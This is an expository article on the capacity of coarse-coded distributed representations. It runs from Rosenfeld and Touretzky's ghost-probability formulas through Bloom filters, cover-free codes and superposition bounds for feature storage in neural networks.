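Neurons have graded activity, so experiments on vision can show how far graded activity helps when several features are present. *Resolution enhancement in neural networks with dynamical synapses* (Fung, Wang and colleagues, 2013) discusses an experiment by Treue and colleagues on MT, a brain area that processes visual motion. Neurons there respond to a broad range of directions, with an average tuning width of about 96 degrees. When a monkey viewed two overlapping sets of dots moving in different directions, the neurons' average response had a single peak until the directions differed by more than about one tuning width. People, however, can tell apart two directions that differ by only about 10 degrees.

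Resolution therefore depends on more than tuning width. Treue and colleagues proposed that the brain recognises two directions because the combined response is too broad to come from one. This explanation relies on graded activity across the population, which on-off units would not provide. Fung and colleagues added timing, using a network model in which connections weaken temporarily after use and activity comes in bursts. When the two inputs fluctuate in strength, the bursts tend to alternate between the two directions even when their average has one peak. This improved the resolution to a quarter to a third of the tuning width, or about 24 to 32 degrees, which is still coarser than human perception.

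Recordings from the same area show a similar limit for speed. In *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* (2026), a decoder could recover two speeds from the population's activity even when the response had only one peak. It worked well when one speed was four times the other, except at the fastest speeds. When one was twice the other, it barely separated them unless both were very slow.

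Decoding depends on the number of objects as well as their spacing. A neuron's response to several objects is often a mixture of its responses to each one alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, analysed common forms of this mixing and found that some make individual objects much harder to decode, increasingly so as the number of objects grows. They suggest that this may partly explain why people do worse on many visual tasks when there are more items. Certain correlations between neurons, together with differences in how neurons mix the objects, can partly offset this difficulty.

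### Which x goes with which y?

Crowding harms a code whose units are broad in every dimension, but a code with separate units for x and y has the binding problem however far apart the features are. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on exactly the same units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Sullins calculated that k points in D dimensions produce k^D possible combinations of coordinates, of which k^D − k are wrong. Ten points in a plane produce 90 wrong positions, and ten in three-dimensional space produce 990.

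Overlapping two-dimensional zones avoid this because each unit stands for a range of x together with a range of y. With dots at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.8), the false positions are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3). If the zones have a radius of 0.1, no zone contains both a false position and a dot, so the units whose zones cover the false positions stay off. The ambiguity returns when the dots are less than about a zone's width apart in both directions, as with the two people at the corners. Broad zones therefore limit the binding problem to short distances, and if features are sparse, few pairs are that close. The problem is also smaller in vision because, as Hinton notes in his lecture, surfaces are generally opaque and people therefore see only one thing at each location.

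Sullins also considered a mixture of the two codes, with separate units for each coordinate and a coarse grid whose cells record roughly which coordinates go together. In a plane with 128 steps along each axis and coarse cells 16 steps wide, this takes 256 + 64 = 320 units, compared with 16,384 for a local code. Sullins counted an error whenever two points fell in the same coarse cell, but sharing a row or column of coarse cells is enough to cause ambiguity. For example, points at (1, 1) and (2, 20) turn on the same units as points at (2, 1) and (1, 20).

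Hinton proposed in 1981 that the brain might use both methods of binding. When a person perceives an object as a whole, separate units can represent its shape, size and position, and those properties are bound because the units are active at the same time. This works for only one object at a time, because with two it would be unclear which properties belonged to which object. An object's parts have to be represented at the same time, so he suggested that units responding to combinations of properties represent the parts.

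O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, answer the objection that such combinations are too numerous by arguing that one unit can stand for several of them. In their example, each of three colours and three shapes has its own unit. One extra unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle is enough to resolve every ambiguity between two objects that differ in both colour and shape. For instance, a red circle with a blue square turns it on, but a red square with a blue circle does not.

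Their example extends to Thorpe's sixteen coloured shapes, but needs two extra units, each responding to a different set of four combinations that includes every colour and every shape once. Ten units can then distinguish all scenes of up to two objects, where a local code uses sixteen. Three objects that all differ in colour and shape allow six ways to match the colours to the shapes. The two extra units, which are on-off, have only four joint states, so the code cannot distinguish all six.

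O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network with 200 hidden units, the units between its input and output, to answer questions about the identity, location and relative position of two objects. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network was right about 95 per cent of the time when familiar objects appeared in new places. Many hidden units had learned to respond to combinations of object, location and relation. The result shows that a network can learn such a code and generalise from it, but it is weak evidence about capacity. Sixteen on-off units have enough joint states to give each of the 62,400 inputs its own, and every input contained exactly two objects, so the experiment did not test crowding. O'Reilly and Busby doubted that combination-coding units alone could solve the brain's binding problems. They thought the brain also needs selective attention,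 which deals with a few objects at a time and so reduces the number of features the code must hold at once.

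## How many symbols can a coarse-coded memory hold?

Symbols have no positions, so crowding can harm a symbol memory only by making an absent symbol seem present. This made the problem simple enough for Rosenfeld and Touretzky to derive formulas for capacity. Before then, people who built networks with coarse-coded memories measured capacity by experiment, if at all, and adjusted their designs by trial and error.

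To store a symbol in the memory they analysed, the network turns on every unit in the symbol's pattern. A symbol counts as present if all the units in its pattern are on. The stored symbols are therefore recorded only in which units are on, whereas a Hopfield network keeps its patterns in the connections between units and settles into one of them at a time.

A ghost is an unstored symbol whose units are all on. The ghost probability P is the chance that at least one ghost appears anywhere in the repertoire after the network has stored k symbols. (P is not the density p.) If a designer sets the limit on P at zero, the capacity is *guaranteed*.

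### Ghosts in a memory of six units

The smallest useful illustration has eight symbols and six units, with three units in each pattern.

| Symbol | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 2 3 | 1 4 5 | 2 4 6 | 3 5 6 | 4 5 6 | 2 3 6 | 1 3 5 | 1 2 4 |

Suppose the network stores A and B. This turns on units 1 to 5, which include all the units of G and H, so all four symbols look present even though G and H are ghosts. Storing G and H instead would have produced the same state, so you can't tell from the memory which pair was stored. If the network stores G after A and B, the state doesn't change, but G is no longer a ghost. Whether a symbol is a ghost therefore depends on what was stored as well as on the memory's state.

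Storing A and H together creates no ghosts, because they turn on units 1 to 4, which contain no other pattern. Of the two, only A uses unit 3 and only H uses unit 4. Rosenfeld and Touretzky point out that there are no ghosts if every symbol that looks present has a unit it shares with no other such symbol.

Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 leave no ghosts and 12 leave two. The other four, such as A and E, turn on all six units, so all eight symbols appear to be present. The guaranteed capacity of this memory is one symbol, and the probability P that a random pair leaves ghosts is 16/28, or 57 per cent.

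### Patterns chosen at random

The easiest case to calculate is the one Rosenfeld and Touretzky call *random receptors*, in which each unit joins each pattern with probability s, independently of everything else. Suppose the network has stored k symbols, and x is a symbol that is not one of them.

- One stored symbol leaves a given unit off with probability 1 − s, so all k of them leave it off with probability (1 − s)^k.
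- A unit shows that x is absent if it belongs to x's pattern and is off. The chance of that is s(1 − s)^k.
- x looks present only if none of the N units shows that it is absent. The units are independent, so this has probability [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N.

There are α − k symbols that could become ghosts. If P is small and k is much smaller than α, the chance that at least one of them does is close to the sum of their separate chances:

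P ≈ α [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N.

The next step is to choose s. If patterns are very small, x has few units that could show its absence. If they are very large, the stored symbols turn on nearly everything and leave few units off. The best choice makes s(1 − s)^k as large as possible. Its derivative is (1 − s)^(k−1) [1 − (k + 1)s], which is zero when

s = 1/(k + 1).

Patterns then have N/(k + 1) units on average, and when the memory holds its full k symbols about 63 per cent of the units are on. With this s, the quantity s(1 − s)^k equals k^k/(k + 1)^(k+1), which is close to 1/(ek) when k is large. Since (1 − 1/(ek))^N is close to e^(−N/(ek)), the ghost formula becomes

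α ≈ P e^(0.368N/k),

where 0.368 is 1/e. Solving for the number of units gives

N ≈ e k ln(α/P).

Each stored symbol therefore requires e ln(α/P) units, or about 50 for a repertoire of a million symbols and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost.

P in these formulas is an average over all the memories the random procedure could generate, so a particular memory may do better or worse.

### Three other ways to choose patterns

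Some applications might not tolerate ghosts at all. The memory's capacity is then the largest number of patterns that can be chosen from N units so that no k of them together cover another. Coding theorists knew of this problem but had not fully solved it, so Rosenfeld and Touretzky simplified it. In their *bounded overlap* scheme, every pattern has L units and any two patterns share at most m, where m is (L − 1)/k rounded down. The k stored patterns can then cover at most L − 1 units of any other pattern, so at least one unit of every absent symbol stays off.

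A counting argument limits how many such patterns exist. No two patterns can contain the same group of m + 1 units, because they would then share more than m. Each pattern contains C(L, m+1) groups of that size, and there are C(N, m+1) in all, so

α ≤ C(N, m+1) / C(L, m+1).

They chose the best L numerically and put this ceiling at e^(0.367N/k) for N below 1,000 and k below 50. They treated it as a limit for guaranteed memories in general, but proofs in coding theory show that the real limit is much lower.

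Good patterns of this kind are hard to find. A search program reached 80 to 90 per cent of the ceiling in the few cases they tried, but it took several minutes for N = 200, k = 5 and m = 1, and the time grew exponentially with m. With these values, each pattern has six units and α cannot exceed 1,326. Random receptors with the same N and k allow about 10,500 symbols if we accept a 1 per cent chance of a ghost. They also doubted that a developing brain could arrange its patterns so carefully.

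*Random fixed-size patterns* remove one weakness of random receptors, which is that pattern sizes vary by chance. A symbol with an unusually small pattern easily becomes a ghost, and one with an unusually large pattern easily creates ghosts. If every pattern is a random set of exactly L units and c units are on, an absent symbol looks present with probability C(c, L)/C(N, L). They calculated how likely each value of c is after k symbols, averaged over it and searched for the best L. For N between 70 and 1,000 the results fitted

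α ≈ 0.0086 e^(0.468N/k) when P = 0.01,

α ≈ 0.0008 e^(0.473N/k) when P = 0.001.

Memories that they built in this way and tested agreed well with the calculation.

This advantage over random receptors persists in very large memories, although they expected it to vanish by the law of large numbers. Pattern sizes become relatively more even as patterns grow, but the rare small patterns still cause a large share of the ghosts. The best fixed pattern size, L, is about 0.69N/k, which turns on about half the units, so an absent symbol looks present with probability of about 2^(−L). In large memories this is about e^(−0.48N/k), compared with e^(−0.37N/k) for random receptors.

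*Partitioned binary coding*, the fourth scheme, divides the units into k slots of N/k units, and each slot holds one symbol. Half the units in a slot hold the symbol's binary code and the other half hold its complement, so no code covers another. Without the complement, storing 10110 would also make 10010 and 10100 look present. This scheme gives α = 2^(N/2k), or e^(0.347N/k), with no ghosts.

The table compares the four formulas for 600 units and 20 stored symbols.

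| Scheme | Repertoire | α for N = 600, k = 20 | Chance of a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded overlap | below e^(0.367N/k) | below about 60,000 | 0 |
| Random fixed-size patterns | 0.0086 e^(0.468N/k) | about 10,800 | 1% |
| Random receptors | 0.01 e^(0.368N/k) | about 620 | 1% |
| Partitioned binary coding | e^(0.347N/k) | 32,768 | 0 |

The exponents are similar, but the repertoires differ. A local code with 600 units has 600 symbols, no ghosts and no limit on how many symbols can be present at once. Random receptors therefore offer no advantage at this size, and without the large-k approximation their formula gives a repertoire of only about 520. With 1,000 units and still 20 symbols present at once, however, they reach a repertoire of over 700,000.

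The slots also do better here than either random scheme. Fixed-size patterns overtake them only at about 40 units per stored symbol, and random receptors only above 200. Rosenfeld and Touretzky included the slots as a reference point and did not regard them as a truly distributed code. A symbol has k different patterns, one for each slot, so checking for it means looking in every slot, and storing it means finding an empty one. In an overlapping code, each symbol has a single pattern, and storing it means turning that pattern on.

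They also gave a practical method for memories with a few thousand units, which is too many to search for the best assignment of symbols and too few to rely on chance. The method assigns symbols to the units in rotation, so that all patterns have the same size, and shuffles them by swapping symbols between units. It then tries more random swaps and keeps each one that does not increase the variance of the overlaps between patterns. The procedure can stop whenever the result is good enough.

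### Three rules of thumb

Rosenfeld and Touretzky drew three rules for designers from the common form of the four results. The first is that capacity grows in proportion to the number of units. If a working memory holds too few symbols, doubling N doubles k, whatever the other quantities are. If capacity grows more slowly than that, the design is probably inefficient.

The second is that repertoire and error trade off one for one. Halving the number of symbols halves the chance of a ghost.

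The third is that N/k matters far more than α/P, which enters only through its logarithm. With 2,000 units and about 50 stored symbols, doubling the repertoire takes about 100 more units, making ghosts ten times rarer takes about 320 more, and doubling the capacity takes another 2,000. They therefore suggest judging a memory by the number of units it needs per stored symbol.

The same exponential makes the limit of a given memory fairly sharp. In a memory with 2,000 random-receptor units, patterns of about 28 units and a repertoire of 15,625 symbols, the chance of a ghost rises from 0.2 per cent with 40 symbols stored to 1 per cent with 48 and 9 per cent with 60.

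### One memory or two?

Coarse coding saves units by sharing them, but Rosenfeld and Touretzky found that a single large memory does not always need fewer units than two small ones. Which needs fewer depends on what the designer knows about how the system will use the memory.

Suppose a system needs two memories with separate repertoires of α symbols, each with capacity k. Kept separate, they need 2ek ln(α/P) random-receptor units in total. A merged memory needs a repertoire of 2α symbols and a capacity of 2k, which takes 2ek ln(2α/P) units. Merging therefore takes 2ek ln 2, or about 3.77k, more units. One explanation is that the merged memory is more flexible, since it can hold more than k symbols from one repertoire as long as the total is no more than 2k.

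Their comparison is a little unfair to the merged memory, however. If two separate memories each have a ghost probability of P, the chance that a ghost appears in at least one of them is nearly 2P. A merged memory with the same overall chance needs 2ek ln(2α/2P) units, exactly as many as the pair, so its flexibility requires no extra units.

They took a single repertoire of 2,000 symbols with P = 0.001, divided it at random into two halves and gave each half its own memory. Each of the k stored symbols is then equally likely to fall in either half, so either memory may have to hold more than k/2 symbols. If k is 10, all ten fall in the same half about once in 500 times, which is more often than the permitted ghost rate of one in 1,000. Each memory therefore needs room for nearly all k symbols. Over the range of k that they plotted, the undivided memory needed 25 to 50 per cent fewer units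 than the two halves together. The saving should shrink as k grows, because larger numbers of symbols tend to divide more evenly between the halves.

A designer who knows that some symbols never occur together, or that two groups of symbols have fixed quotas, can use that knowledge by building separate memories. Otherwise, one pool of units is safer.

### A test on a working system

Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured the capacity of the triple memory in DCPS, Touretzky and Hinton's production system, which has 2,000 units and 15,625 possible triples. Touretzky and Hinton had chosen lists of six letters for each position as a compromise. Longer lists would give each triple more units and make it less sensitive to noise, but the memory would fill up sooner.

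The memory's fields are structured because another part of the network has to break triples into their letters. When Touretzky and Hinton first drew the units' letter lists at random, triples commonly had as few as 20 units or as many as 36. A triple that wasn't stored but had many active units could then be hard to tell from a stored one. They evened out the number of units per triple by swapping letters between units, which lowered the standard deviation from 4.9 units to 1.5.

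Rosenfeld and Touretzky stored random triples one after another until a ghost appeared, and did this 10,000 times. They first reported the experiment in *Four Capacity Models for Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories* (1987). The chance of a ghost reached 1 per cent at 48 triples, compared with the 51 predicted by the random-receptors formula, and they concluded that the structure of the fields reduces capacity only a little.

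The ratio α/P is 15,625/0.01, or 1,562,500, and its natural logarithm is 14.26. Multiplying by e gives 38.8 units per stored triple, so the predicted capacity of 2,000 units is 51.6 triples. Without the large-k approximation, P is 0.9 per cent at 51 triples and 1.2 per cent at 52, so the memory can hold 51 triples with P below 1 per cent.

However, this prediction assumes the best possible pattern size, which for 51 symbols is about 38 units. DCPS has patterns of about 28, because the chance that a given unit responds to a given triple is s = (6/25)^3 = 0.0138. With that value the formula becomes

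P ≈ 15,625 × [1 − 0.0138 × (0.9862)^k]^2000,

and P reaches 1 per cent at k ≈ 48, the capacity they measured. The smaller patterns account for the whole shortfall, and the structure of the fields need not have caused any of it.

The structure does reduce capacity, though. Random receptors are the wrong comparison because their pattern sizes would have a standard deviation of about 5, while those of DCPS are nearly equal. With unstructured random patterns of exactly 28 units each, the same 2,000 units would hold about 65 triples. DCPS holds about a quarter fewer.

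The likely cause is that similar triples share units. Two triples with two letters in common share nearly six of their 28 units on average, whereas two unrelated random patterns share about 0.4. An absent triple can be mistaken for a stored one when several stored triples each share two letters with it. Roughly allowing for this overlap lowers the estimate for even-sized patterns from 65 to the mid-forties, close to the measured 48. DCPS gains about as much capacity from its even pattern sizes as it loses from its structure, so the comparison with random receptors made the structure seem almost harmless.

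### Capacity in use

DCPS normally holds about six triples, far fewer than 48. If only capacity mattered, about 245 random-receptor units with patterns of 35 units would hold six triples at the same 1 per cent risk. Some of the difference is a margin for damage and noise, and some comes from the strict rule that all of a symbol's units must be on.

That rule does not suit a memory from which the network also deletes triples. To delete a triple, DCPS turns off all its units, including any it shares with triples still in memory, so a stored triple soon loses a unit or two. Touretzky and Hinton found that a stored triple still had 76 per cent of its units on after they deleted 24 random triples, but only 64 per cent after they deleted two triples that each shared two letters with it. Storing the triple again turns all its units back on.

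They therefore treated a triple as present if about 75 per cent of its units were on. This makes ghosts easier to create. The table shows the average percentage of units on for the best-supported triple not in memory.

| Triples stored | Very similar, such as F A x | Random | No letters in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 38 |
| 5 | 86 | 49 | 47 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 20 | not given | 74 | 66 |

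The memory holds about 20 random triples by the 75 per cent rule, but only four very similar ones. Even the strict rule fails with ten similar triples. Touretzky and Hinton call this *local blurring*. After the network has stored F A A, F A B, F A C and so on, you can no longer tell from the memory whether F A P is present, though it is still clear that G S Q is not.

The capacity of a structured memory thus depends on what it contains, and the formula's figure of 51 applies only to triples chosen at random. Touretzky (1986), in *BoltzCONS*, used the same memory design to represent lists and trees as sets of triples. He counted a triple as present if at least 70 per cent of its units were on, and he put the reliable capacity of 2,000 units at roughly a dozen triples.

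### Giving up capacity for generalization

Some networks use coarse coding to make the representations of similar items overlap. David Rumelhart and James McClelland's *Learning the Past Tense* (1986) describes one that learns to produce the past tense of English verbs. The network represents a word as a set of *Wickelphones*, which Wickelgren proposed in 1969. A Wickelphone is a speech sound together with the sounds before and after it, so "came" has three. With 35 sounds and a word-edge marker, there are 45,325 possible Wickelphones. A local code for them on both the input and the output side would need about two billion connections.

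Rumelhart and McClelland instead used 460 input units and 460 output units, which they called *Wickelfeatures*. Each unit responds to a combination of three phonetic properties, one for each sound in the triple. For example, one unit responds to any vowel between a stop consonant and a nasal consonant. Each Wickelphone turns on 16 of the 460 units.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky treat this as a structured symbol memory like that of DCPS, because each unit's field is again a block made from three lists. In DCPS the lists are arbitrary, whereas here the sounds in a list share a property, so a single active unit gives some information about the word. The lists also differ greatly in length, since there are twelve vowel sounds but only one symbol for the edge of a word. Rosenfeld and Touretzky found that this unevenness made the capacity hard to estimate, though it seemed adequate for the task.

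Similar Wickelphones share more units than random patterns would, which reduces the number that can be stored without ghosts. If the patterns were random, 460 units could hold about ten of the 45,325 Wickelphones with a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, according to the random-receptors formula. That is enough for most verbs. Two random patterns of 16 units would share about half a unit on average, whereas replacing a "k" with a "g" in the Wickelfeature code changes one property of one sound and leaves 12 of the 16 units the same. Six pairs of sounds have identical codes, so storing a Wickelphone that contains one sound of a pair always creates a ghost that contains the other.

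Rumelhart and McClelland then blurred the code further. Whenever a unit came on, the network also turned on about 90 per cent of the units that shared its middle sound and one of its two neighbouring sounds. They saw this as a trade-off between telling verbs apart and generalizing from one verb to another. They found heavy blurring sped up generalization and still left the verbs distinct enough.

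After training on 420 verbs, the network produced over 90 per cent of the correct Wickelfeatures for 86 new verbs. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs among them, the correct past tense was among its strong responses. It also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged". Rosenfeld and Touretzky attribute this success to the overlap between the patterns of similar-sounding Wickelphones, the same kind of overlap that causes local blurring in DCPS.

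## How do the 1988 formulas compare with proven limits?

Computer scientists and coding theorists had studied coarse-coded symbol memories under other names before Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed them. Results from those fields agree closely with the 1988 formulas for memories that allow a rare ghost. They also show that capacity grows much more slowly than the 1988 formula implies when a memory must never produce a ghost.

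### Ghosts as Bloom filter errors

In 1970 Burton Bloom described a way to record a set of items in an array of bits that all start at 0. Each item has a list of positions in the array, scattered as if at random. To add an item, a program sets its positions to 1. To look an item up, the program checks whether all of the item's positions are 1. A stored item always passes, but an absent one sometimes passes too.

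A Bloom filter is equivalent to the memory with random fixed-size patterns, with bits as units, items as symbols, and false positives as ghosts. A Bloom filter's error rate is the chance that one particular absent item looks present, whereas P is the chance that at least one absent symbol among the α does. The chance for one symbol must therefore be about P/α.

A short calculation shows why the best patterns turn on half the units. If every pattern has L units, the fraction of units still off after k symbols is

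q ≈ (1 − L/N)^k ≈ e^(−kL/N).

An absent symbol looks present if all L of its units are on, which has probability of about (1 − q)^L. Since L = −(N/k) ln q, this probability is e^(−(N/k) · ln q · ln(1 − q)). The product ln q · ln(1 − q) is greatest at q = 1/2, where it equals (ln 2)², or about 0.480, so

α ≈ P e^(0.480N/k).

Rosenfeld and Touretzky obtained exponents of 0.468 and 0.473 by fitting formulas to values computed for memories of up to 1,000 units. Both are within 3 per cent of 0.480, and the shortfall seems to come from the fit. For 600 units, 20 stored symbols and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, their exact expression gives a repertoire of about 18,000, the Bloom formula gives 18,200 and their fitted formula gives 10,800. About 20 extra units would raise the fitted formula's figure to about 18,000.

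Counting the possible sets of symbols gives a minimum to compare with the formula. An on/off code needs at least log₂ C(1,000,000, 20), or 338, units to give every set of 20 symbols from a repertoire of a million its own state. For the same repertoire, with 20 symbols present and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, fixed-size patterns need about 770 units and random receptors about 1,000. Fixed-size patterns therefore use a little over twice the minimum, which is modest for such a simple way of storing and checking symbols.

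### Memories that never produce a ghost

A memory has guaranteed capacity k if no k patterns together cover another one. Kautz and Singleton introduced collections of this kind in 1964 as *superimposed codes*, and mathematicians also call them *cover-free families*. In 1982 D'yachkov and Rykov proved a limit on their size. D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2014), in *Bounds on the rate of superimposed codes*, give its exact form. For a fixed k and a large memory,

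N ≥ k² log₂ α / (2 log₂[e(k + 1)/2]).

The number of units must therefore grow almost as fast as the square of k. In the 1988 formula for guaranteed memories, α < e^(0.367N/k), it grows only in proportion to k.

The table compares the 1988 formulas with the proven limits using the ratio log₂ α / N, the number of bits of repertoire per unit in a large memory. The proven upper limit comes from a sharper version of the limit that D'yachkov and colleagues calculate step by step. The last column gives the ratio that random codes are proven to reach.

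| k | 1988 formula | Partitioned binary coding | Proven ceiling | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.322 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.199 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.0882 | 0.0833 | 0.0830 | 0.019 |

The 1988 formula equals the proven upper limit at five stored symbols and exceeds it at six. At 50 symbols, the upper end of the range studied, its value is more than twice the limit.

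### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula came from a limit on the number of patterns of L units when any two patterns share at most m units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky treated this limit as exact for large memories in which N, L and m keep fixed proportions. An example with 200 units and k = 5, which is not in their paper, shows that the limit is not exact.

At most four patterns of 71 units fit in this memory if no two may share more than 14 units, yet the fitted formula gives a repertoire of about 2.4 million and the counting limit is about 16 million. Each pattern covers more than a third of the memory, so in any large collection two patterns share about 25 units on average. Five patterns with overlaps of at most 14 would need at least 5 × 71 − 10 × 14 = 215 units, which is more than the memory has. Enlarging the memory in the same proportions leaves the maximum at four.

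A large collection therefore needs smaller patterns, of at most about N/k units, with overlaps of at most about N/k² units. The counting limit is then roughly k^(N/k²), so N must be at least about k² ln α / ln k. This bound has the same form as D'yachkov and Rykov's, which also covers patterns of unequal size and patterns with larger overlaps.

For 200 units and k = 5, the ceiling for the bounded overlap scheme falls to about 35,000 symbols if we apply the same check to the patterns that share one unit, then to those that share two, and so on. The overlap-1 patterns that their search program looked for are limited to 1,326. An algebraic construction gives more symbols with fewer units. It arranges 187 units in 11 columns of 17 and gives each symbol a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², with all arithmetic done modulo 17. The symbol's pattern consists of the unit at height y in each column x. There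 are 17³ = 4,913 quadratics, and two different ones agree in at most two columns. Five stored symbols can therefore cover at most ten of another symbol's 11 units, so there are never any ghosts. Random fixed-size patterns on 200 units give over a million symbols if we accept a 1 per cent chance of a ghost.

The next table applies these results to a repertoire of at least a million symbols. The last column uses the same construction, with cubics for k = 20 and quadratics for the other values of k.

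| k | Units with a 1% chance of a ghost | Units with no ghosts, proven minimum | Units with no ghosts, from curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 770 | about 820 | 3,721 |
| 50 | 1,920 | about 4,100 | 10,201 |
| 100 | 3,830 | about 14,000 | 42,411 |

Doubling k from 50 to 100 doubles the number of units needed if rare ghosts are acceptable, and multiplies it by between three and four if they are not. The rule that capacity grows in proportion to N holds for memories that allow rare errors, but not for guaranteed memories that give each symbol a single fixed pattern, where capacity grows roughly as the square root of N. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's first rule of thumb would therefore make even the best possible memory of this kind look badly designed.

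The two requirements differ so much because a guarantee has to hold for every set of k symbols, including the few whose patterns together cover another symbol's pattern. With random patterns such sets are very rare, but they almost always exist.

### When a local code is just as good

A guarantee can also remove the advantage of coarse coding altogether. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved that a ghost-free memory can have more symbols than units only if

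N ≥ (k + 1)².

Erdős, Frankl and Füredi had conjectured this in 1985. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, came close with a bound of k² + k + 2. With 900 units and 30 stored symbols, a ghost-free memory can therefore have at most 900 symbols, the same as a local code, whereas the 1988 formula allows about 60,000.

In the proof, each pattern is a list of N zeros and ones. If there are more than N patterns, they cannot all be linearly independent, so two separate groups of patterns, suitably weighted, add up to the same total on every unit. Each pattern in one group is therefore covered by the patterns in the other, and by the no-ghost condition, covering it takes at least k + 1 of them. An averaging argument then gives the bound.

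The bound is exact whenever k + 1 is a prime or a power of a prime. For k = 30, 961 units can be arranged in a 31 by 31 grid, with each straight line through the grid serving as a pattern, again with arithmetic modulo 31. There are 992 lines, and any two share at most one unit. Thirty stored lines therefore cover at most 30 of the 31 units on another line. With 961 units, coarse coding represents only 31 more symbols than a local code.

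When the repertoire is much larger than N, it seems to be an open question how close guaranteed codes can come to the 1982 limit. D'yachkov and colleagues announced codes that match the limit to within a constant factor, but *Disjoint pairs in set systems and combinatorics of low rank matrices* (2024) still lists the best known constructions as weaker by a factor of log k in the exponent.

### Why the slots escape the limit

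Partitioned binary coding has no ghosts, and its repertoire of 2^(N/2k) gives it 1/(2k) bits per unit. In the first table, this rate passes the proven ceiling at k = 6, and the gap widens as k grows. This doesn't contradict the ceiling, which applies only if each symbol has one fixed pattern. In partitioned coding, a symbol's pattern depends on which slots are already full. Two symbols in the same slot could together cover a third, but the scheme never puts them there. It avoids the quadratic loss in capacity by checking which slots are full before it stores a symbol.

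### Units that add

In all these memories a unit is either on or off, so it keeps no record of how many symbols turned it on. If k stored symbols together turn on every unit in the pattern of x, the units are in the same state whether or not the network has also stored x. No readout can therefore overcome the limit for guaranteed memories. According to *2-cancellative hypergraphs and codes* (2011), Kautz and Singleton studied codes in which different sets of up to k symbols always produce different states. These codes are subject to the same limit.

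Units that add their inputs keep more information. Suppose each feature's pattern is a list of N positive or negative weights, and the network's activity is the sum of the patterns of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's value. A *linear readout* then estimates each feature with its own weighted sum of the units.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many units, N, are needed to estimate the values of α features to within ε, for every input with at most k nonzero features and values between −1 and 1. They first showed that random patterns are enough when N is about 4k² ln α / ε². If each weight is set to +1/√N or −1/√N at random, the overlap between two patterns exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−Nt²/2), so with this many units all the overlaps can stay below ε/k. The k features present then disturb any estimate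 by less than ε in total. With α = 1,000,000, k = 20 and ε = 1/2, this comes to about 88,000 units, which is less than a tenth of what a local code needs but over a hundred times as many as a Bloom filter with a 1 per cent error needs.

They also proved that no choice of patterns and readout weights can do much better. Up to a constant factor, N must be at least

(k² / log k) · log(α/k).

The argument uses a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The table has rank at most N because only N units lie between the features and the readouts. A low-rank table cannot have ones on its diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere, so any large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. It follows from a theorem about graphs that at least 2k features interfere with some readout. At least k of these push it in the same direction, and when k such features are present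 and no others, the error exceeds ε.

Garg and colleagues proved that a limit of the same form holds when features are only present or absent and each readout just has to decide which by applying a threshold to its weighted sum. D'yachkov and Rykov's limit also has this form, and both leave a factor of about log k between the proven minimum and the codes known to work.

### Typical sets and worst cases

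The square of k comes from the worst case. With random patterns over N units, each feature present disturbs a readout by about 1/√N. If all k disturbances have the same sign, they add up to k/√N, so keeping the total small requires N to grow in proportion to k². If the signs are mixed, the disturbances largely cancel and total about √(k/N), so N needs to grow only in proportion to k.

A better arrangement of patterns cannot make the typical disturbance much smaller. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1, the average squared response to other features is at least (α − N)/(N(α − 1)), which is close to 1/N when α is much larger than N. Seven random codes tested in the paper came within 0.05 per cent of this minimum.

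Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved the corresponding result for features that are present at random. They used a weighted sum followed by a threshold, and let P be the chance that the readout gets any feature wrong. If the patterns are evenly spread and their overlaps are well below 1/ln α, it is enough to have

N ≈ 8k ln(2α/P).

This is the random-receptors formula with 8 in place of e. For guaranteed recovery of every set, they found that k can be only about √N/2, even with the most evenly spaced patterns possible. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 units. The guarantee there covers any three features at once, though the readout also recovers one particular set of six exactly.

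Thresholds help when rare errors are acceptable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one unit, whose activity is the first feature's value minus the second's. A readout that assigns positive activity to the first feature and negative activity to the second fails only when both are present. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, this readout leaves about 1 per cent of each feature's variance unexplained. The best weighted sum without a threshold leaves half unexplained, however rare the features are.

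### Compressed sensing

A readout that considers all the features together can avoid the quadratic cost without accepting any errors. *Compressed sensing* is the study of how to recover a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. Its best-known method looks for all the combinations of feature values that would produce the observed activity, and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable patterns, and random ones will do, this recovers every set of k features exactly when N is of the order of

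k log(α/k).

This is the same order as the minimum number of on/off units given by a counting argument. Shi and colleagues point out that some of these results seem to conflict because they hold under different conditions. The table compares the conditions, leaving out constant factors.

| Units | Readout | Sets it must handle | Order of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | All units in the pattern on | Nearly all | k log(α/P) |
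| On/off | Any | Every one | Between k² log α / log k and k² log α |
| Adding | Weighted sum, with or without a threshold | Every one | Between k² log(α/k) / log k and k² log α |
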